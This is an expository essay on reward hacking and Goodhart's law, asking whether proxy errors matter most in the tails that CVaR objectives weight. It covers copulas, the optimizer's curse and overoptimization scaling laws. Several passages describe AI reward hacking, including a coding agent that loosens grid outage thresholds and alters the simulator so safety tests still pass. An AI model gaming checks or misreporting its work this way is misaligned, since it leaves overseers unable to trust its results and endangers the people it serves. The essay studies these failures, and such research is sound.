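# Do proxy and true objectives diverge most in the tails that risk-averse objectives emphasize?

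## Proxies, outcome tails and risk-averse objectives

A proxy objective is a score that an agent optimizes in place of what its designer cares about. Designers of AI systems use proxies because human preferences are too complex to write down exactly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that optimizing a reward function that only approximates the true one often produces undesirable results. Researchers call this reward hacking. Most recorded cases have been harmless, and the designer can usually repair the objective.

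Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, usually maximizes the expected total reward, but a good average can hide a rare disaster. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the example of planning a path to an organ for surgery, where a route that is shortest on average is no use if it sometimes runs too close to an artery. A common risk-averse alternative is to maximize the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average score of the worst outcomes. Banking regulation uses the same measure. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose in safety-critical applications as preventing rare but catastrophic events.

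An agent that maximizes the CVaR of a proxy scores each policy by its worst outcomes under the proxy, then chooses the policy with the highest score. That choice between policies is different from ranking the outcomes of a single policy. It can therefore be wrong to infer that CVaR is immune to proxy errors among a policy's highest-scoring outcomes because it depends only on the worst ones, or that it gives extra weight to errors among the lowest-scoring outcomes.

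### The true objective, the proxy and the error

Suppose a courier firm wants its customers to get their parcels promptly and intact. It cannot observe every delivery, so it scores each one from the record in the driver's handheld scanner. The true objective, V, is the delivery's actual value to the customer, and the proxy, U, is the score. The proxy error is X = U − V, which is positive when the score is too high and negative when it is too low.

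Errors can have either sign. X is positive when a driver scans a parcel as delivered while it is still in the van. It is also positive when a parcel arrives on time with its contents crushed, which is a missed disaster because the outcome is terrible but the score is fine. X is negative when the scanner's battery dies at the door and the record shows the parcel as lost while the customer is already opening it, which is a false alarm.

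### Conditional value-at-risk

Suppose a driver's next delivery has ten equally likely outcomes, scored −20, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 10. The −20 is a lost parcel. The mean score is 4.

CVaR at level α is the average score of the worst α share of outcomes. At α = 0.2, it is the average of the two worst scores, −20 and 2, which is −9. At α = 0.1, only the lost parcel counts, so the CVaR is −20. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. If the share includes only part of an outcome, that outcome gets proportionally less weight. At α = 0.15, for example, the 2 gets half the weight of the −20, and the CVaR is about −12.7.

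There are two standard formulas, and Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, set out both. The variational formula is

CVaR_α(U) = sup over b of { b − E[(b − U)⁺] / α }

Here b is a threshold and (b − U)⁺ is the shortfall below it, which is zero for any outcome that scores b or more. The formula subtracts the expected shortfall, divided by α, from b and takes the largest result over all choices of b. With α = 0.2 and b = 2, only the lost parcel falls short, by 22, so the expected shortfall is 2.2 and the result is 2 − 2.2/0.2 = −9. Any b between 2 and 4 gives the same answer, while thresholds of 0 and 6 give lower values, −10 and −10.5. The formula is useful because an algorithm can search for the threshold and the policy together.

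The dual formula arrives at the same number by reweighting outcomes:

CVaR_α(U) = inf over q of E[qU], where 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1

CVaR is the lowest mean that can be produced by multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor q, where no factor exceeds 1/α and the factors average to one. At α = 0.2, the cap is 5. The lowest mean comes from assigning a factor of 5 to each of the two worst deliveries and 0 to the other eight, which again gives −9. Godbout and Durand call 1/α a "perturbation budget", which is smallest at α = 1 and grows as α falls. They also point out that because the factors only multiply, an outcome with zero probability under the policy keeps zero probability, however small α is.

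Ni and Lai identify a distinct amplification mechanism: an error concentrated in the lower tail can count up to 1/α times as much under CVaR as under an expected-value objective. Suppose the −20 is a mistake, and the "lost" parcel turned up late, for a true value of 0. The mistake lowers the mean by 2 and the CVaR at α = 0.2 by 10. If the −20 stays and an error instead inflates the best delivery from 10 to 60, the mean rises from 4 to 9, while the CVaR stays at −9.

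"Risk-averse" has a second meaning in AI safety. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, recommends training AI systems so that resources have diminishing marginal utility for them. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A CVaR maximizer with α = 0.5 would make the same choice because the worst half of the gamble is worth nothing. Diminishing utility rescales the value of each outcome, whereas CVaR keeps the scores and changes their weights. From here on, "risk aversion" means the CVaR kind.

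### The size of errors and the distance from the base policy

A random quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines this formally as e^(tx) · P(X > x) going to infinity for every t > 0. A quantity is light-tailed if this probability falls faster. Normal distributions and all bounded quantities have light tails, while lognormal distributions, Pareto distributions and financial returns have heavy tails.

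Light and heavy tails differ in how likely an already extreme value is to be even more extreme. A normally distributed quantity that is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above, as Thomas and Kwa (2023) note in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. For a Pareto quantity whose tail falls as 1/x², a value above 4 has a 64% chance of being above 5. Since the proxy score U is the sum of true value V and error X, a very high score can come from a high V, a high X or some of each. If V and X are both normal, the most likely explanation is a mixture, because an extreme value of either one is disproportionately improbable. If both are heavy-tailed, the score is probably almost all value or almost all error.

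The definition covers one direction at a time, so an error can have a heavy upper tail and a light lower one. The calculation above also treats value and error as independent, which real proxies seldom guarantee. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and constructed a case with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where the goal is small. Pushing the proxy higher then drives the goal to its minimum. When the goal and error are both normally distributed, they found that the goal keeps rising even if the two are dependent, provided the goal varies more than the error.

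Optimization also moves an agent away from the behaviour on which the designer fitted the proxy. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of this shift. For a new policy P and a base policy Q, it is the sum over possible actions x of P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)), in nats. This is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over the actions the new policy takes. If the base policy gives a particular reply one time in a thousand and the new policy gives it every time, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

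KL divergence is widely used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fit language models to human judgements. Developers first train a reward model, which serves as the proxy, on people's choices between outputs. They then train the language model to maximize its reward minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the model they started with. According to Kwa and colleagues, the penalty's main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the language model's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

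### Goodhart's law

Proxies that fail when they are optimized are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms, building on an earlier taxonomy by Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart, the mildest form of Goodhart's law, occurs because selecting for a high score on a noisy proxy also selects for noise. Suppose the score is the sum of true value V and noise X, which are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variance. An option that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, which is still higher than the 1.5 expected from an option that scores 3. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

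In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches conditions in which the usual relation between proxy and true objective no longer holds. This can happen because a simple formula fits well within the range of the collected data but badly outside it, or because the process that generates the data changes. The failure can occur at the bad end of the scale as well as the good end. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. The strongest winds are also the destructive ones, so the gauge is wrong for the worst outcomes.

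The other two mechanisms require more than selection. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades without improving their learning. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents exploit the choice of metric to pursue their own goals.

### Outcome tails and selection

Much of this discussion uses "tail" for both outcome tails and the effects of selection, and answering the question requires separating the two. An outcome tail consists of the best or worst outcomes that chance produces under one fixed policy. Selection is the choice of one policy among many by its estimated score, which favours policies whose estimates are too high. If a hundred policies are equally good and the estimates carry normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate will be too high by about 2.5 on average.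 This overestimate comes from comparing the policies and doesn't require an improbable outcome under the winning one.

The formal model of Marklund and colleagues separates chance from the agent's choice of policy. The environment gives each policy a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent computes the expected proxy reward of each distribution, then chooses among the policies by taking the one with the highest value (the argmax).

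Godbout and Durand write the standard objective as the argmax, over policies, of the expected return, and the risk-averse objective as the argmax, over policies, of the CVaR of the return. Using CVaR changes only the number that summarizes each policy, and both objectives still select the policy with the highest number.

Two policies for the courier firm illustrate the consequence. Under the first, the driver completes the round and scans each parcel at the door, which yields the ten scores above. We assume these scores are accurate, so U = V. Under the second, the driver scans every parcel as delivered before leaving the depot and leaves the parcels there for days. Every scan is on time, so every delivery scores 8, but its true value is −12.

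| Policy | Mean of U | CVaR of U at α = 0.2 | Mean of V | CVaR of V at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan at the door | 4 | −9 | 4 | −9 |
| Scan at the depot | 8 | 8 | −12 | −12 |

Scanning at the depot is a reliable exploit, meaning a policy that earns a high proxy score every time while its true value is low. The expected-value maximizer chooses it because its mean proxy score is 8, compared with 4 for the alternative. The CVaR maximizer also chooses it, because its CVaR is 8, compared with −9. Lowering α does not help, because the exploit scores 8 in all ten outcomes and so has a CVaR of 8 at every α. Under the true objective, the exploit has both a lower expected value and a lower CVaR than the alternative.

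Risk aversion can even cause the bad choice. Suppose the exploit scores 3 on every delivery and nothing else changes. The expected-value maximizer now goes back to honest delivery, because its expected score is 4. The CVaR maximizer still scans at the depot, because the exploit's CVaR is 3 and honest delivery's is −9. The proxy is most wrong about the exploit, which CVaR favors because it never scores badly.

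This fits Marklund and colleagues' account of what causes catastrophe. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot running an untrained network, for example, falls over. A superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary reward function would do everything in its power to reach the highest-reward states, which may look nothing like today's world. The danger comes mainly from competent search for a high score, not from bad luck under a fixed policy. Their theorems assume an agent that maximizes an expectation, so they do not directly cover a CVaR maximizer, but a CVaR maximizer also searches for a high score.

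The outcome tails still matter, because an erroneous score changes the choice of policy only through the number that summarizes the policy, and the mean and the CVaR respond to different errors. Writers have taken four views of which errors matter. The first is that a proxy fails at both extremes, because imperfectly correlated quantities diverge wherever either is extreme, as Lewis (2014) explains in *Why the tails come apart*. The second is that the damaging errors are in the upper tail, since optimizing a proxy U for a true objective V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V", as the Arbital entry *Goodhart's Curse* puts it. On this view, CVaR seems to be a partial remedy. The third is that the lower tail is the concern, because risk aversion magnifies the proxy's mistakes there, including false alarms. The fourth is that an agent will game any risk measure it optimizes, so moving the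 emphasis from one tail to the other mostly changes which exploits it finds.

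## The view that proxies fail at both extremes alike

*Why the tails come apart* gives examples of two quantities that rise together across a population, though the person at the very top of one is seldom at the very top of the other. Players in the NBA, the top American basketball league, average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet thousands of taller American men don't play in it. The players with the fastest recorded tennis serves were not the best players of their time. The highest earners tend to be very intelligent, perhaps 3 to 4 standard deviations above average, but their wealth is much further above average than that.

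One possible explanation is a hidden trade-off, in that being extremely tall might make a player less agile. Lewis accepts that such trade-offs are common but doubts that they explain every example, and offers an explanation that doesn't need them. If we plot two correlated quantities against each other, the points usually form a tilted ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. An ellipse is rounded at its ends, so the point furthest to the right is not quite the highest. Lewis's examples all come from the top end, but the bottom end is rounded in the same way, so the worst scorer on one measure is seldom the worst on the other.

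Lewis also gives a numerical example, in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two traits are independent and normally distributed. Ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are 3 above. The ten are richer on average. But the most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in that trait, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above. Adding the two traits gives 5.5 for the richest of the ten and 6 for the richest of the 500, so the richest person probably isn't one of the ten most intelligent. In simulations run by one commenter on *Why the tails come apart*, the correlation had to exceed about 0.95 before the top scorer on one measure was usually the top scorer on the other.

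Someone choosing between charities should expect that the one with the highest estimate isn't actually the best. In Lewis's model, it is still the best bet, because no other charity has a higher expected value.

The blogger Scott Alexander later extended the argument to concepts and moral views. Scandinavians rank happiest when surveys ask people to rate their lives overall, and Latin Americans when surveys ask about positive emotions. Both measures would rank a millionaire with a loving family above a prisoner in chronic pain. Moral theories likewise agree about ordinary cases, such as giving to charity and stealing from the poor, but diverge when taken to extremes. A utilitarian might then fill the universe with drugged rats, and a religious believer might want everyone to sing hymns all the time.

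Alexander doubted that an ellipse still describes these cases. A person with an exceptional grip also has a fairly strong arm, but one theory's ideal world can be an abomination under another. He compared the theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then go to opposite ends of the map. The ellipse is a case of regressional Goodhart, while the train lines are closer to extremal Goodhart because the true value can fall as the score rises. Alexander's extreme worlds are all somebody's ideal, so they give little reason to think that the theories differ as much about the worst worlds. This makes them weak support for the view that proxies fail at both extremes alike.

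### The calculation for normal variables

The symmetry is exact if U and V have a joint normal distribution. Suppose we measure both in standard deviations from their means and call their correlation ρ. Then

E[V | U = u] = ρu

With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, an outcome that scores 3 has an expected true value of 2.7, and one that scores −3 has an expected true value of −2.7. The expected error is (1 − ρ)u, where u is the score, so its size grows in proportion to the distance from the mean and is the same in both directions. Lewis's post gives the example of a score of +4 that predicts an outcome of only +2. It attributes this to an R² of 0.5, but the prediction requires a correlation of 0.5. An R² of 0.5 means a correlation of about 0.71, which predicts +2.8.

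The same formula works for groups of outcomes. The worst 5% of values of a standard normal variable lie below −1.645 and average −φ(1.645)/0.05 ≈ −2.06, where φ is the normal density. With ρ = 0.9, the worst 5% of outcomes by proxy therefore average −2.06 on U and −1.86 on V, and the best 5% average 2.06 on U and 1.86 on V.

The errors at the two extremes are the same size but have opposite signs. Outcomes picked for their low scores are on average less bad than they look, so an agent that relies on those scores will be too cautious. If it relies on high scores instead, it will get less than it expects, because outcomes picked for those scores are less good than they look. This is some reason to worry more about the upper tail even when the two tails are symmetrical.

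However, the low-scoring group leaves out the bad outcomes that the proxy overrates. Given the true value, the expected score is E[U | V = v] = ρv, so with ρ = 0.9, outcomes with a true value of −3 score −2.7 on average and look milder than they are. Only about 64% of the truly worst 5% are also among the worst 5% by proxy. Most of the others score just above the cutoff. An outcome with a true value of −3 has only about a 0.1% chance of scoring above −1.4, so the proxy very rarely misses a disaster by a wide margin. This follows from assuming a normal distribution, and a real proxy may miss many more.

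For a single fixed policy, the two kinds of mistake can cancel out. U and V both have a CVaR of −2.06 at α = 0.05 because we gave them the same distribution. The proxy puts some of the wrong outcomes in the worst group but still gives the correct CVaR. This match depends on the proxy's scale. If U is V plus independent noise and the correlation is again 0.9, the standard deviation of U is about 1.11 times that of V. The CVaR of U is −2.29, which makes the policy look riskier than it is.

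The cases that score worst on the proxy and those that score worst on the true objective overlap less as the two groups get smaller. At ρ = 0.9, the overlap is 64% for the worst 5%, 54% for the worst 1%, 44% for the worst 0.1% and about 25% for the worst one in a million. The figures are the same for the best cases. For normal variables with any correlation below one, the overlap goes to zero as the groups shrink. Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, show a similar decline in correlation. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.80, the correlation among cases where both exceed a threshold is 0.48 at a threshold of one standard deviation and 0.14 at four.

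At high correlations the overlap shrinks very slowly. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (2016) gives an index of 2/(1 + ρ) for how fast joint extremes become rare. This implies that the overlap for the worst share q falls roughly as q^((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)), where the exponent is about 0.05 when ρ = 0.9. So the limit of zero matters little at the levels of α in normal use, provided the proxy is good and the normal model is right.

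### Where the symmetry comes from

The two ends match because an ellipse looks the same after half a turn around its centre, a property Frattarolo (2025) calls central symmetry in *Copula Central Asymmetry of Equity Portfolios*. Elliptical distributions, including the normal, have this property, but two variables can be strongly correlated without it.

To compare the ends of other distributions, statisticians replace each value with its rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The joint distribution of the ranks is called a copula. It describes how the two variables go together and leaves out how each one is distributed by itself. Tail dependence is a property of the copula, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard definitions, which for a proxy and a true objective are

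λ_L = limit, as q → 0, of P(V is in its worst share q, given that U is in its worst share q)

λ_U = limit, as q → 0, of P(V is in its best share q, given that U is in its best share q)

These are the limits of the overlaps above, so both are zero for normal variables with a correlation below one. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that tail dependence does not depend on the two variables' separate distributions, so whether the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed is a further question.

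Frattarolo shows that central symmetry of the copula makes tail dependence equal at the two ends, but it need not be zero. Fissler and Pohle (2023), in *Generalised Covariances and Correlations*, give the example of a Cauchy copula, also elliptical, whose tail dependence coefficients are both 0.292 even when its rank correlation is zero. Extreme values of one variable then often come with extreme values of the other, at either the same end or the opposite one.

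The Clayton copula has no such symmetry. It gives the probability that U's rank is below a and V's rank is below b as

C(a, b) = (a^(−θ) + b^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

where a larger θ means a closer relationship. If we set both ranks to q and divide by q, we get the overlap of the two worst groups, (2 − q^θ)^(−1/θ). As q shrinks, this tends to 2^(−1/θ), which is the lower tail dependence that *Efficient Bayesian estimation for flexible panel models for multivariate outcomes* (2017) reports. The upper tail dependence is zero. Reversing both rankings produces the mirror image, the survival Clayton copula, which has upper but no lower tail dependence, as *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) notes.

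A fair comparison needs the same overall correlation in each case. A suitable measure is Kendall's tau, the probability that U and V put two random outcomes in the same order minus the probability that they put them in opposite orders. *Explicit Finite-Sum Tail Risk Measures for Hierarchical Market–Credit Copula Aggregation* (2026) gives tau as (2/π) · arcsin(ρ) for normal variables and θ/(θ + 2) for the mirrored Clayton copula. The second formula also holds for the ordinary Clayton, because reversing both rankings doesn't change tau. A correlation of 0.9 between normal variables gives a tau of about 0.71, which both Clayton copulas match when θ is about 4.97. In all three cases below, the proxy and the true objective therefore put about 86% of pairs of outcomes in the same order.

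| Relationship between U and V | Overlap of worst 5% | Overlap of worst 1% | Overlap of best 5% | Overlap of best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 54% | 64% | 54% |
| Clayton | 87% | 87% | 24% | 6% |
| Mirrored Clayton | 24% | 6% | 87% | 87% |

The differences are just as large in the values themselves. Suppose U and V are each normally distributed and joined by the Clayton copula. An outcome that scores −3 then has an expected true value of about −2.98, so the proxy is almost exactly right. Outcomes that score 3 or 4 both have an expected true value of only about 1.3. At the very top of the proxy's range, V is distributed like the highest of about six random draws, and a higher score adds almost nothing to its expected value.

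The mirrored version has this problem in the lower tail. The proxy identifies the best outcomes well, but a true disaster scores only about −1.3 on average, however terrible it is. About one outcome in ten scores lower. A designer who knew only either proxy's correlation could not tell which tail held the larger errors.

### Evidence from equity markets

One commenter on *Why the tails come apart* objected that financial markets do the opposite of what Lewis describes. Sectors move largely independently in ordinary times but all fall together in a crisis. Someone replied that the sectors might always be correlated, but that the narrow range of returns in normal times hides it. Another said that sectors fall together because most of the links between lenders and borrowers pass through a tightly connected financial sector, so trouble there spreads everywhere.

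The objection is hard to test because looking only at extreme returns changes the correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same. Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, give the example of two normal variables whose correlation is 0.5 overall but only 0.18 when both are more than one standard deviation below their means. A test should therefore compare the correlation in real crashes with the one that a normal distribution predicts for crashes.

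Ang and Chen made this comparison for portfolios of US stocks and the US market. Correlations were on average 11.6% higher than a normal distribution implies when both were falling, but statistically indistinguishable from the normal prediction when both were rising. Longin and Solnik found the same pattern between countries, using monthly returns from 1958 to 1996 in the five largest stock markets. They rejected the normal model for large losses but not for large gains. Correlation rose in falling markets but not in rising ones, so volatility alone didn't explain the difference.

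More recent work suggests that the asymmetry varies over time. Frattarolo tested daily returns on US portfolios separately for each year from 1927 to 2023 and found less asymmetry in the later part of the period. When he grouped stocks by industry, however, he found asymmetry in the crash years of 1987, 2008 and 2020. His test detects whether dependence differs between the two tails, but not which tail has the stronger dependence. *Impact of External Shocks on Global Major Stock Market Interdependence* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic moved European markets from symmetric dependence to a pattern more sensitive to bad news, while Asian markets changed in the opposite direction.

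Cryptocurrencies show a more consistent gap. *Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* (2026) found stronger dependence among large losses than among large gains in all 89 time windows it examined. Even so, upper-tail dependence between Bitcoin and Ethereum was above 0.7, far from the zero that a normal model would predict.

These results support the commenter's claim about crashes, but they concern pairs of share prices rather than a proxy and its true objective. Shares fall together because something damages many companies at once, and a proxy tracks disasters well only if their causes also lower the score. When one of the courier firm's vans breaks down, its parcels are late and the scanner records them as late, so score and value fall together. When a driver crushes the parcels, their value falls but the score stays the same. A firm whose worst days come from breakdowns can therefore trust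 its lowest scores much more than one whose worst days come from crushed parcels, even if the overall correlation between score and value is the same at both firms.

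## The view that the damaging errors lie in the upper tail

A proxy's errors can do more harm at the top of the scale even if they are no larger there. An agent that optimizes a score takes the options that score highest. If the proxy underrates a good option, the agent takes another one, and the designer loses only the difference in value between them, which is usually small when there are many good options. But the agent may take a terrible option that the proxy overrates, and then the designer bears the whole loss.

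### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's Curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described the effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their example of three equally good options whose estimates have independent normal errors. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, which rises to 1.54 with ten options.

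The general proof compares the chosen option, i, with the truly best option, j. The overestimate is i's estimate minus i's true value. This is at least i's estimate minus j's true value, because j has the highest true value. That is at least j's estimate minus j's true value, because i has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, this last difference averages zero, so the overestimate averages at least zero. The proof doesn't require the values to be means, so if an agent has an unbiased estimate of each policy's CVaR and picks the policy with the highest estimate, that estimate will also tend to be too high.

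The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, because errors then rarely change the choice. It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, because an error that all the options share does not change their ranking.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that an overestimate does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. If the estimates are all equally noisy, the option with the highest one is still the best bet. Choosing that option can be a mistake when some estimates are much noisier than others. In an example from Arbital, five options are truly worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. With normal errors, one of the bad options has the highest estimate about 90% of the time. The highest estimate averages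 nearly $100, but the chosen option is worth about −$17 on average.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation. The ten true values in the example have a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. An agent that starts from a normal prior with those figures would choose well, because it would revise an estimate of $100 for a noisy option down to about −$3, and an estimate of $12 for a precise option only to about $11.70. Arbital objects that the prior and the noise estimates may be wrong, and that a wide search will find the options where they are most wrong. It raises a similar doubt about making an agent risk-averse when the agent is uncertain about human values.

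Goodhart's Curse, a term coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, extends the argument to errors in how the goal is defined. Suppose a designer teaches an AI system a score U meant to match V. When the system searches for high U, it will tend to find outcomes where U exceeds V, especially where the teaching went badly. This can happen even if the system isn't hostile. A more capable system searches more options, so it can find smaller flaws in U.

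One example is a system trained to produce smiles (U) as a proxy for happiness (V). Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, so the best outcomes by V also score fairly well on U. But making molecular smiley faces would produce vastly more smiles and almost no happiness, so the best outcomes by U are nearly worthless by V.

The entry says that the exact conditions for the curse were still unclear when it was written. It attributes to Garrabrant a counterexample in which U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, so V keeps rising with U on average.

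### Extremal Goodhart

V can fall if an extreme score comes from different causes than an ordinary one. Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of height and basketball. Taller people tend to be better players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Another example is the human taste for sugar, which evolved when sugary foods were scarce and went along with good nutrition. People who now seek out as much sugar as they can become less healthy.

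Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of this kind of break. The true value equals the score plus one constant up to some score a, and the score plus a different constant above it. If the second constant is much lower, data from below a don't show the drop. An oversimplified formula can fail in the same way without any break, because the terms it leaves out may be tiny in the observed range but large in the range that a search for high scores reaches.

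*Goodhart Taxonomy* also has a geometric example. Suppose the score U and the true value V are normal and correlated, but only points inside a circle around the mean are possible. If the radius is 4 standard deviations, the true value can be as high as about 2.6 at a score of 3, but only about 0.9 at a score of 3.9, and it must be average at a score of 4. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of a few random points will probably do well on both measures, but with an enormous number of points, they will get a score near 4 and a true value close to average.

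The circle is symmetric, so the lowest possible score also goes with an average true value. The two ends differ because an optimizer searches for high scores, which are unfamiliar, and reaches low ones only by accident. Common accidents also tend to be in the data that the designer used to fit the proxy. The courier firm has years of records of late and lost parcels, but it may have no records of drivers scanning every parcel at the depot until it starts rewarding high scores. This argument is weaker for disasters too rare to appear in the records, because their scores are as untested as those at the top.

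The harm an agent can do by searching for high scores depends on what it can change. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare the baseline value, which is what people get if nobody deploys the agent, with the orthogonal value, which is what they get from a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The orthogonal value is typically far worse, because people have changed the world to their benefit. They define a catastrophe as the agent undoing those benefits.

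*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, their earlier paper, describes a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score rises, and so does the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could fix this flaw after learning of it. But a proxy that is safe from the start would need to identify good outcomes that the agent can bring about in each environment it might face. Under the assumptions of Marklund and colleagues, the information required grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability that a capable agent can bring about even the most attainable outcome.

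Weaker optimization can avoid the problem. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty let the agent do better than an uninformed policy. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

### Measurements of overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an early measurement of how the true objective changes as an optimizer pushes a proxy higher. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one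 the proxy scores highest.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

Best-of-n: gain = d(A − B·d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(A − B·ln d)

A and B are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

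Independent normal noise can't turn a gain into a loss, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a reward model might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. B was smaller for larger reward models, which they interpret as greater robustness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

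A newer law includes the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because M enters through its logarithm, doubling the useful KL divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, further optimization stops helping and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

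These experiments are good evidence that searching for high scores finds overrated outputs. They provide little evidence about whether errors at the low end are less harmful, because they did not vary which end of the scale the errors were on.

### Why errors at the top dominate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, made that comparison mathematically. They start from the usual RLHF objective, with β as the size of the KL penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by

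exp(U/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. At β = 0.1, an output that scores 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of an output that scores 0, and about 2.7 times the weight of one that scores 0.9.

Their theorem assumes that the true values of the base policy's outputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as they would be if we measured each output by its percentile. An output's true value is then also its chance of beating a random output from the base policy. The theorem also assumes that the proxy is a reordering of the true values, so the set of scores is the same but some may be assigned to the wrong outputs.

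Under these assumptions, the proxy's errors have no effect on the KL divergence, which depends only on β and the overall distribution of scores. For small β, it is about ln(1/β) − 1. Comparing two proxies at the same β is therefore fair, because both policies have moved equally far from the base. If v(u) is the true value of the output that scores u, the policy's expected true value is

E[V] = ∫₀¹ v(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

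An error at score u counts in proportion to exp(u/β), so errors at high scores count exponentially more than errors at low ones.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with one proxy that reverses the order of the best c% of outputs and another that reverses the order of the worst c%. The two reversals have the same shape and differ only in their position on the scale, so the reversal at the top lowers the expected true value by exactly exp((1 − c)/β) times as much, with c written as a fraction. When c = 0.1 and β ≈ 0.041, which gives a KL divergence of about 2.2 nats, reversing the top 10% lowers the expected true value from 0.959 to 0.925. Reversing the worst 10% lowers it by about 0.00000000001, over three billion times less.

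Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes primarily from errors in the high-reward region, and they designed their training experiments around this idea. But whether this holds depends on how strong the optimization is. Suppose a proxy ranks the top 10% correctly and reverses everything else. At 2.2 nats, the resulting loss is about 0.07, twice the loss from reversing the top 10%. At 2.9 nats, the policy produces little outside the top 10%, so the loss is only 0.006, compared with 0.060 from reversing the top 10%.

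The weight also depends on an output's proxy score, whatever its true value. Reversing the order of the top 10% only shuffles outputs that are all truly good, so even the strongest optimization can't push the expected true value below 0.9. If the proxy instead swaps the scores of the best 1% and the worst 1%, the expected true value drops to about 0.74 at 2.2 nats. The outputs responsible are in the upper tail of the proxy and the lower tail of the true objective. The most damaging error in this model is therefore giving top scores to disastrous outputs, which is a different problem from failing to tell excellent outputs from great ones.

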